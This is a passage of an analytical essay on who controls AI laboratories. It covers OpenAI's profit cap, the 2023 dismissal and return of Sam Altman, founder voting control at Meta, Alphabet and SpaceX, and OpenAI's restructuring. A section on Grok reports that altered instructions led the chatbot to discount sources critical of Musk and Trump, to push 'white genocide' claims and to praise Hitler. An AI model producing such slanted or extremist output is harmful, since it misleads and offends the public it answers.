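
Only a minority of OpenAI's directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, for example on payouts. The board had eight members in March 2019, so at most three could have had stakes, and at least five would have been free to vote on a payout. Reid Hoffman was a director, and his charitable foundation was among the first investors. OpenAI did not explain whether a foundation's stake counted as the director's own.

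### What happens to a $10 million investment

OpenAI limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in. Anything above that went to the nonprofit. If an investor puts in I dollars with a cap of c times the investment, and the stake comes to be worth V dollars, then

the investor gets V or cI, whichever is smaller, and

the nonprofit gets V − cI if that is positive, and otherwise nothing.

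Suppose someone invests $10 million in the first round and the stake grows to $3 billion. The investor's return is capped at 100 times the investment, or $1 billion, and the nonprofit gets the other $2 billion. Both sums exist only on paper until the company pays out profits or somebody buys the stake.

If the stake had reached only $900 million, the investor would have kept all of it. TechCrunch pointed this out on the day of the announcement and reported worries that OpenAI might end up no different from any other AI startup. A cap of 100 times would not limit returns at most startups, because hardly any investment grows that much. But OpenAI had already predicted that if it succeeded, it would create value "orders of magnitude" greater than what it owed to investors and staff.

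Later investors negotiated their caps individually. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. If the cap were nine times the investment, the same $10 million stake would pay the investor $90 million and the nonprofit $2.91 billion.

OpenAI's cap on investor returns determined who received the profits, but the power to stop a release came from the nonprofit's control of the company. At most, the cap made investors slightly less eager for risk, because an investor who had reached it gained nothing from further growth. Investors below the cap had the same reasons to want profit as any other investor.

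### Promises made before the money arrives

DeepMind and OpenAI both relied on setting limits before signing deals. Founders lose most of their power to refuse terms once they sign, so they should get the limits in writing while the other side still wants something from them. Turner quotes Hassabis telling his biographer that he had at first wanted a "trustless" way to ensure safety, meaning one that would not depend on anyone at Google keeping their word. OpenAI's purple box served a similar purpose. Investors who disliked the terms could stay away, and those who signed could not later say they hadn't been told.

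OpenAI had the better design because its investors had less power to break their promise. At DeepMind, Google promised to accept limits but also owned the company, so the founders were relying on Google to restrain itself. At OpenAI, the investors accepted limits and the nonprofit kept control, so an investor who changed his mind about the cap on returns could not remove any directors.

But both promises cost little when Google and OpenAI made them. In 2014 DeepMind probably had little that an army would want to buy, so Google gave up very little by ruling out military sales. After the merger, most of Google's best AI came out of DeepMind, and keeping the promise would have meant turning away governments as customers for its main models. OpenAI's cap cost the first investors nothing unless their stakes grew a hundredfold. Once the technology worked, breaking either promise became much more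 profitable.

### The need for capital

A laboratory's promises to earlier investors do not bind later ones. A laboratory that is always short of computing power always needs new investors, and they can ask for better terms as a condition of paying. A parent company can get better terms without asking, because it sets the laboratory's budget every year. On this view, a laboratory's promises are reliable only to the extent that it can do without the next payment.

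OpenAI's plans changed quickly under this pressure. In March 2019 it said that it would focus on research rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had built safe AGI. In July, Microsoft became its preferred partner for selling technology short of AGI. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that there was no contradiction, because licensing would pay for the mission and OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license anything, so it would refuse any licence that went against the mission. He was right that OpenAI could legally refuse, but refusing is harder for a company that needs the income.

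The usual argument for accepting outside capital is that a laboratory without it keeps its principles but has no influence, because someone else builds the powerful systems and makes the decisions. Hassabis knew when he sold DeepMind that the AI race would depend on money, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's biography of him. Google gave him the steady funding that OpenAI and Anthropic were still struggling to raise twelve years later. He also came to prefer trust to arrangements designed to work without it, and told Mallaby that he wanted to be present when a safety issue came up so he could help decide it.

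Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind until June 2026, asks what Hassabis has achieved by having a say in Google's decisions. Turner resigned after Google let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. He says the deal made no binding concessions to employees who had raised ethical concerns, and argues that if Hassabis couldn't win even one in that case, it is hard to see when he would. He grants that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, which outsiders cannot rule out. Hassabis denies having compromised. He told Perrigo that the world had become more dangerous, that companies needed to work with governments, and that "nothing's changed about our principles".

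Turner concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve, and eventually laws. But by Hassabis's account, DeepMind did have a contract. Nobody outside Google had both the right and a reason to enforce it. The argument about influence shows that a laboratory needs money, but not that it needs a parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic both raised huge sums without selling themselves outright, although OpenAI did so partly by loosening its promises.

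By 2023 OpenAI had changed its rules so that the first investors' cap would rise over time. The Information reported that in 2025 OpenAI said it would remove the caps, as part of a restructuring that it argued would satisfy a commitment to newer investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank. Without a cap, the investor in the example keeps all $3 billion. The nonprofit now has an ordinary stake in the company instead of a claim on the excess, but it can still appoint and remove the directors.

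## November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman and he returns

OpenAI's nonprofit board could still dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or staff, and on Friday 17 November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday, he was set to return, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

### The board and its evidence

OpenAI's board had six members that November. Three worked at the company: Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. These three held no shares in the company, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced the dismissal.

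Sutskever had doubted Altman's judgement since at least 2017, and by late 2023 he had been thinking about removing him for at least a year. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* (October 2025), he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left during 2023, reducing the board from nine members to six. This gave Sutskever and the outside directors, who would have been a minority on the old board, four of the six votes.

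The outside directors, probably through D'Angelo, asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about his removal, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) adds that Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

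Sutskever did not check Murati's accounts with the other people involved. For example, she complained that Altman had misreported a lawyer's view on the safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, but Sutskever never asked the lawyer. In his deposition, he said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review, and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

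The outside directors also had complaints. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She also said that Altman lied to other directors to try to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that was more favorable to Anthropic than to OpenAI. But Sutskever said in his deposition that he thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish. He had discussed her removal with Altman and at one point supported it, though weeks later he voted with her to dismiss Altman.

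### From Friday to Tuesday

The four directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and named Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). On Friday they announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that they had lost confidence in him, but they gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as an executive. He quit that day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) lists three more departures, including that of the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

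Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, got no warning. By Saturday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers preparing papers for a new company to take in people from OpenAI, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. That weekend OpenAI's directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy about it" and remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive". Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

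By Sunday Murati was trying to bring Altman back, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. In a second statement, they stood by Altman's dismissal and said his "lack of transparency" had kept them from supervising the company. That night Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." She told him the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and just did not want his "hand on agi".

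Nadella offered Altman and Brockman a new AI unit at Microsoft and said he would hire everyone else at OpenAI too. On Monday, OpenAI's staff threatened in an open letter to accept his offer. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien report. Meanwhile, Nadella told an interviewer that "surprises are bad" and that OpenAI's governance would have to change (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*).

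On Tuesday 21 November the two sides settled, and Altman became chief executive again. D'Angelo kept his seat and was joined on a new board by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and the new board promised an independent review. It also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer, according to Altman and Taylor in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*.

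### Why a lawful decision did not hold

Nobody overruled the board. After Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still three of the four remaining directors, and no investor or employee had the right to remove them. They could have refused to reinstate Altman. But Friday's dismissal had only ended his authority to give orders, and the company still needed somebody else to give them and people willing to follow.

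The directors had not prepared anyone for that. According to Toner, Murati told them she did not want the interim job unless they could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought this was backwards, because staff would look to Murati to decide whether the dismissal was legitimate. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Shear, whom the directors had chosen to carry out their decision, threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing, so he apparently did not know what the decision was based on.

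Staff knew even less. The directors had a 52-page memo of allegations but published only a few sentences. Much of the memo was second-hand, and publishing it would have exposed Murati as its main source, which may be one reason they kept quiet. Murati could have told her colleagues that her complaints had contributed to Altman's dismissal, but Toner said she seemed "totally uninterested" in doing so. Nadella could not get a clear explanation either. In court he called the affair "amateur city" and guessed that "jealousies" had played a part, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

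Many of the staff also owned shares, and investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy some of those shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. No buyer would pay that for a company whose leaders and researchers were leaving, so employees who wanted to sell had a strong reason to want Altman back quickly. Nobody knows how many signed the letter for this reason. Sutskever said he had not been worried about losing his own stake, which was worth about $5 billion two years later.

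Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable. People who quit in protest usually have to find new jobs, may lose the value of their shares, and can't be sure their colleagues will follow. Nadella removed most of these risks. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins 2026) reports that he acknowledged in court having offered up to $29 billion to bring Altman and others to Microsoft. Shared equally among everyone at OpenAI, that would have been nearly $38 million each. Microsoft also ran OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, so people who moved could have continued much the same work.

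More than 700 of about 770 employees, or at least 90%, signed the letter, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Field puts the number above 750, which would be about 97%.

At a meeting after the dismissal, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this was inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer was arguably a correct description of her duty, though many people have treated it as absurd. The nonprofit existed to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and it is easy to think of cases in which that would mean closing the company. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think this was such a case.

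OpenAI's collapse would not have stopped the work, because the same people would have built the same systems at Microsoft, where directors answer to shareholders and the nonprofit had no say. If Toner and her colleagues had held out, they would have kept full control of an organisation that no longer built anything. Even a director who cared only about the mission therefore had a good reason to settle.

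### The law firm's review

In December 2023 the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had described their reasons accurately and had acted within their "broad discretion" in dismissing Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

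The findings on procedure were harsher. The directors had acted in a hurry, without warning the people most affected, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman answer the complaints. They had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and attributed this to the board's inexperience. He hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

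Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. After the review, the board declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat. These ties are a reason for some caution about the summary, especially since the full report stayed private. But a whitewash would probably not have included the concession that the old board told the truth about its reasons, and Taylor told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

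### Where the witnesses disagree

Most of the people involved testified under oath in the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. The trial did not settle whose account was right, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, 2026).

The witnesses disagree most about Altman's honesty. Toner testified to "a pattern of behavior" that included resistance to the board's oversight. Murati said that he told one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman blamed "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board," in testimony quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Several witnesses who worked closely with him made similar complaints, which gives those complaints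 some weight. But these witnesses had talked to each other, and the memo drew heavily on one of them, so their accounts are not fully independent.

Whether safety played a part depends on the meaning of safety. California Insider reports that the directors' reasons included concerns about safety protocols, which seems to contradict WilmerHale. Toner has denied that a technical advance frightened the board, and Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". These accounts are consistent if the directors had stopped believing what Altman told them, including about safety reviews, but were not afraid of any particular model. Murati's text about his "hand on agi" fits this reading. If it is right, the directors were worried about who would control AGI, as the founders had been in 2017.

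Murati's role is harder to explain. She supplied the evidence, took Altman's job and then led the campaign to give it back to him. Toner called her "remarkably passive" after the dismissal. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. Both accounts may be fair. Murati could have thought Altman a bad manager and still been appalled by what happened when he left, and she does not seem to have explicitly pressed for his dismissal.

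Nadella denied demanding that the board reinstate Altman. He told the court that he wanted to hire the staff himself because "we wanted to hang on to the band." He also objected to two possible new directors, Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business, and the investor Bing Gordon, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. In a text thread with Altman, Microsoft's technology chief gave Greene a "strong, strong no", according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. Neither candidate joined the board. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it, GeekWire reports.

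### Powerless, clumsy or rightly overruled

After their defeat, Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, but that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* blames "raw money power" for the failure of the nonprofit's firewall. On this view, the board's legal control was effective only for decisions that staff and investors would accept.

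The share sale, Microsoft's $29 billion and Nadella's influence over the choice of directors all support this. But the settlement also limited Altman and Microsoft. Altman was off the board for more than three months and had to accept an investigation. Microsoft got an observer but no vote, and the nonprofit still controlled the company. Investors could presumably have got more if they had held all the power.

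Others think the board's power was sound but these directors used it badly. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises the journalist Keach Hagey's account, describes a board that came to distrust Altman but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. WilmerHale's findings on procedure support this view, and Sutskever's deposition reflects even worse on the directors. The memo named people the board might want to talk to, but he could not recall the directors discussing whether to do so. A more careful board would have interviewed them, found a successor who agreed with the decision and had an explanation ready for Friday afternoon.

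More preparation would have taken time and involved more people, any of whom might have told Altman. Sutskever kept the memo secret because he expected Altman to outmanoeuvre the board if he heard about it, and Altman's success in winning his job back within four days suggests that this fear was reasonable. Still, the directors could have checked the evidence more thoroughly without telling Microsoft, and they could have asked Murati beforehand whether she would defend the decision in public. They seem to have lost the staff's support mainly because they did neither.

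A more favourable view of the revolt is that staff and investors acted as a proper check on the board. Four people had nearly destroyed a company of 770 on evidence they had not verified, and no shareholder, member or voter could remove them. Employees knew the company better than directors who came in for meetings, so if nine in ten of them think a decision is a disaster, their opinion is useful evidence. The revolt also led to the investigation that the directors had skipped.

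Pressure from employees and investors was a poor check, though. The signatories had not seen the memo, so they could not judge whether the dismissal was justified, only whether they liked its consequences. The first signatory had supplied much of the evidence and didn't tell the others. Many stood to gain financially from Altman's return, and nobody knows how many signed because everyone around them was signing. Unlike the directors, employees and investors have no legal duty to humanity. They may have been right about Altman, but the same pressure would have brought him back if they had been wrong.

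Of these explanations, clumsiness has the most direct evidence, because two of the board's own choices for chief executive would not defend its decision. That doesn't show that a careful board would have won. The poor preparation, the pending share sale, Microsoft's offer and the chief executive's popularity all coincided, and there is no second case without one of them for comparison. OpenAI's directors were also trying to remove a person, not to stop a model, and staff who would leave over their boss might or might not accept a three-month delay to a release.

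The staff's power depended on their numbers and on having other jobs to go to. Several hundred employees had brought Altman back by threatening to leave together, but a few safety researchers who later resigned could not keep their own team going. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led the team working on how to control AI far smarter than people, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up his team. Hetzner reports that departing employees had also risked losing their vested shares if they criticised the company, under a clause that Altman said embarrassed him and had never been enforced.

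## 2023 to 2026: Companies controlled by one or two founders' votes

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX build large AI models, and their founders hold enough votes to elect the directors. Mark Zuckerberg can do this alone at Meta, as can Elon Musk at SpaceX. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can do it at Alphabet if they agree. At OpenAI, by contrast, no shareholder had the legal power to overrule the directors when they dismissed Sam Altman.

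### Meta and Alphabet

Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's shares but has 60.8% of its votes, almost entirely through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists 342 million Class B shares in April 2026 and 2.2 billion Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Zuckerberg owns nearly all of the Class B shares, according to PRI's page on the shareholder proposal *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*.

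That proposal failed, but outsiders can estimate how the other shareholders voted. Support for ending the dual-class structure in 2026 was 26.5% with Zuckerberg's votes and 85.2% without them. These figures imply that he cast about 69% of all the votes, a share that was higher because many other shareholders didn't vote. *Meta AGM Results* reports 82.7% support for one director, John Elkann. If Zuckerberg voted for Elkann, only about 44% of the other votes were in Elkann's favor.

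Zuckerberg's majority mattered less in the votes on AI. A proposal for oversight of Meta's use of data in AI got 10.2% of the vote, and one on data protection and AI chatbots got 6.6%. By the same arithmetic, they got about 33% and 21% of the other shareholders' votes, so both would have failed without him. Even if every share had carried an equal vote, Meta's shareholders would probably not have been a strong check on its AI work.

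Alphabet, the parent company of Google and Google DeepMind, has three classes of shares, which carry one vote, ten votes and no vote. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 52.7% of the votes. They own about 11% of the company, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal. At Alphabet's meeting on 5 June 2026, all ten shareholder proposals failed. The proposal for equal votes got about 31% of the total vote, but an estimated 96% of the votes not held by insiders.

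Page and Brin are directors, and Alphabet (2026) nominated them again in its proxy statement, but Sundar Pichai runs the company and has no block of votes to protect him. Zuckerberg and Musk do not need anyone else's agreement, but neither Page nor Brin has a majority alone, so if they disagreed about an AI system, the other shareholders could decide between them.

### How xAI became part of SpaceX

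Musk has controlled his AI company, xAI, since 2023, through several changes of owner and legal form. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), from Nevada's business registry, dates its formation to 9 March 2023. It was a benefit corporation whose stated aim was a "material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reports that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its progress every year and to publish a report. These requirements would have given the public some information, but they did not let anyone overrule Musk.

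xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. His control of xAI stayed the same, but the company no longer had the same duties to society or had to report on them. Nobody outside the company had to agree to the change.

On 28 March 2025 Musk's xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which he also controlled. xAI paid entirely in shares, and Musk valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion (Bloomberg, *Musk's xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal*, 2025). He was in effect both buyer and seller. Afterwards a single company owned xAI's chatbot, Grok, and the network where Grok answers people in public. The deal gave outsiders no right to information, because both companies were private and so did not have to publish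 their finances (Ortutay, *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion*, 2025).

SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats the acquisition and the purchase of X as deals between businesses under common control. xAI's investors became minority shareholders in SpaceX, a rocket and satellite company that had moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas two years earlier.

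The deal also led to more votes for Musk. xAI had promised him shares if its value rose, and under SpaceX these would have been ordinary shares with one vote each. In March 2026 SpaceX replaced that award with 302 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. He can vote them now, but he keeps them only if SpaceX reaches certain market values and builds very large data centres away from Earth.

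In January SpaceX had granted Musk a billion Class B shares whose vesting depends on the company's market value and on a permanent Mars colony of at least a million people. He can already vote these shares too. The two awards carry about a fifth of all SpaceX votes. Without them he would still have about 78%, so for now they mostly protect him against dilution.

### What SpaceX's new shareholders can do

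SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. In its prospectus, SpaceX put Musk's voting power after the sale at 82.4%. His shares, including those he has yet to earn, came to about 46% of the company. Barchart's *Elon Musk Owns Nearly Half of SpaceX* later put his economic stake at 48.4%.

SpaceX's listing gave outsiders more information, because the company now has to publish audited accounts and describe its risks, but they can do very little with it. Only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and he holds 91.6% of Class B. Fund overseers pointed out in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026) that he can lose his job only if he votes to remove himself.

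At companies with dual-class shares, the board can usually dismiss the chief executive, although a founder may then replace the board. Meta's directors, for example, could dismiss Zuckerberg and explain their reasons before he replaced them. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk, and governance experts told Wang and Binnie of Reuters that his protection goes beyond the norm.

Class B shareholders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which means five on a board of eight. Musk could still choose most of the directors and be safe from dismissal with a much smaller stake. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them, he would need only slightly more than that number, less than 4% of the company, to have a majority of the class.

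SpaceX shareholders need 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the expected offering price, to sue the directors on the company's behalf or to put most proposals to a vote. To make such a proposal, they must also have held their shares for six months and must seek support from holders of at least 67% of the votes. The bylaws also rule out class actions and jury trials in shareholder disputes. SpaceX admits that courts might refuse to enforce some of these rules, although a federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company.

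Some checks on Musk's control remain. Stock exchange rules require an audit committee made up only of independent directors, and SpaceX has this committee review most deals with Musk's other companies. Government regulators can also investigate, and the 3% share threshold does not apply to them.

Musk may soon combine his companies further. Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that the two companies' boards formed special committees in October 2026 to explore a merger. They had not settled terms by early December. Any deal would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Musk does not own that many, so Tesla's other shareholders could block the merger, though SpaceX's other shareholders could not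 outvote him.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

A chatbot follows standing instructions from its company, and an engineer can change them in minutes without retraining the model. Changes to Grok's instructions have altered its public answers several times, and it is often unclear who decided to make them.

In February 2025 users found an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee who used to work at OpenAI had added it without asking anyone. He said Musk was not involved and that xAI had removed the instruction. The company did not name the employee.

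On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review and monitor the chatbot around the clock. It did not say who had made the change or why. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had made similar claims, but there is no public evidence that he ordered the change.

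Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on 8 July 2025. A few days earlier, xAI had instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI apologized on 12 July and blamed a code update that had been live for 16 hours. It said the update contained old instructions that led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please. xAI did not say who had approved the update.

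Musk's role in another change that week is clearer. Someone asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. By the next day, its answer had changed to low birth rates, according to a New York Times report that September.

If xAI's explanations are right, a single employee could change the answers a widely used AI system gave the public, and neither Musk's votes nor his position prevented it. Outsiders had no good way to check those explanations, because xAI was a private company investigating itself. When Musk wanted the system to give a different answer, he could apparently get one within a day without asking anyone outside the company.

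### The case for founder control

Supporters argue that extra votes let founders plan for the long term instead of worrying about each quarter's share price, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* explains. This could help with safety, because investors could not replace a founder who delayed a release for more testing. Anthropic makes a similar argument for its own structure, which combines extra votes for its founders with a trust.

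Having one person in charge should also make responsibility clear, as it would have at OpenAI in 2017. But xAI blamed unnamed employees when it explained Grok's behaviour in February and May 2025. It is not enough for the public to know who is in charge if nobody can make that person explain a decision or bear the consequences.

### The case against it

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) ask in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance* whether investors can be sure that Musk, then 54, will still be a suitable leader at 74 or 84. They also point out that he can spend as much time as he likes elsewhere. He was often away from Tesla while buying Twitter and later while leading DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting effort.

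The law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel write mainly about risks to investors. They worry, for example, that Musk could make deals that favour his other companies, which is mostly a problem for SpaceX's shareholders. They also worry that he could sell most of his shares and keep control. That could affect everyone else too, because a founder with a small stake loses less money if an unsafe product damages the company.

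Succession is even less certain. Most of Musk's SpaceX shares are in a trust that he manages. If he died or became incapacitated, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to whoever took over his trusts. Bebchuk and Kastiel note that the prospectus does not name these people. Class B shares can keep their ten votes when they pass to family members. In 2017 OpenAI's founders worried about who would inherit Musk's control of a company that did not yet exist, and the same question now applies to SpaceX, which is training large AI models.

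The argument that founder control allows a long horizon and the argument against an irremovable leader both concern the founder's power to overrule investors. He can use it to be more careful than other shareholders would like, or less careful, and the share structure favours neither. Founder control therefore seems a poor safeguard for a system that could do great harm, unless someone else can stop the founder. The votes on AI at Meta suggest that ordinary shareholders may not be the right people to do that.

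### What share returns can show

Investors often accept founder control. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, found that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among technology companies, 15 of 31 did. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also reports Ritter's comparison of technology listings going back to 1980. Three years after listing, companies with dual-class shares were on average about 19 percentage points ahead of similar stocks, and companies with a single class were 2.4 points behind.

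This is decent evidence that investors have not generally suffered in those first years. But the extra votes may not have caused the higher returns, because founders of the most promising companies can demand better terms, so companies with dual-class shares may have been stronger to begin with. Three years is also too short to test Bebchuk and Kastiel's worry about a founder who declines with age.

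The returns are even weaker evidence about public safety. A share price reflects harm to other people only if investors expect the company to pay for it through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If a company's model helped criminals hack into hospitals and the company never paid for the damage, its shares could still beat the market. Ritter's averages also come from companies that mostly had no way to cause a catastrophe, so they are almost no evidence of how founders behave when their companies could cause one.

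## 2024 to 2026: OpenAI's restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI's nonprofit still legally controlled the company after November 2023, but in 2024 the company's leaders proposed ending that control. Under their plan, the commercial business would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit no longer oversaw. The nonprofit would have been one of the world's richest charities, with little or no say over what OpenAI built. OpenAI said the nonprofit would pursue "charitable initiatives in sectors such as health care, education, and science". Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of the restructuring, quoted that description with some alarm.

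OpenAI's lawyers later argued in court that the company had to restructure to compete in an expensive race against Google DeepMind, as The Decoder (2026) reported. Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, unsuccessfully asked a federal court in November 2024 to block the restructuring. In April 2025, twelve former employees told the same court that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had more influence than any of these critics. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so both supervise it. Kathy Jennings of Delaware began a review on 9 October 2024, hired outside lawyers and an investment bank, and worked with Rob Bonta of California. If they had objected, OpenAI would probably have had to fight them in court while asking investors for billions of dollars.

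On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general for this decision. Jennings's account is plausible because no court had stopped the first plan, though she had an interest in taking credit. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025.

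### How a 26% owner appoints every director

After the restructuring, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's stake at 27%, or around $135 billion. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so. If every share had carried one vote on directors, the other shareholders could have outvoted the Foundation by almost three to one.

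The OpenAI Foundation holds a special class of shares, called Class N, in addition to its 26% stake in the company. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* with OpenAI (2025), the Foundation's board has "the sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors for as long as the Foundation keeps those shares. It can also remove directors. These powers don't depend on the size of the Foundation's stake. If OpenAI issued new shares to other people equal to a quarter of those that already existed, the Foundation's stake would fall to 20.8%, but it would still appoint every director. Mark Zuckerberg's voting majority at Meta would shrink in the same situation.

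Investors also cannot easily dilute the Class N shares or vote to eliminate them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares, change its mission, sell itself or amend its charter in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder. It needs the same approval for most new kinds of shares that carry a vote on directors.

The memorandum describes the Foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but not its power to remove them. Another class of shares, Class B, is partly exempt from the rule on new voting shares, so its holders may have some vote on directors. Even if they could remove a director, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

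The Foundation's board could also decide to give up the Foundation's Class N shares. The board appoints OpenAI's directors, and its members choose their own successors, so neither shareholders nor the public elect the board.

### A duty that excludes shareholders

On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests. This duty is stricter than the balancing a PBC normally requires. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls it the most important concession the attorneys general won.

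If the directors delay a dangerous model, for example, they are not allowed to count the lost revenue as a cost to shareholders, so investors would have very little ground for complaint.

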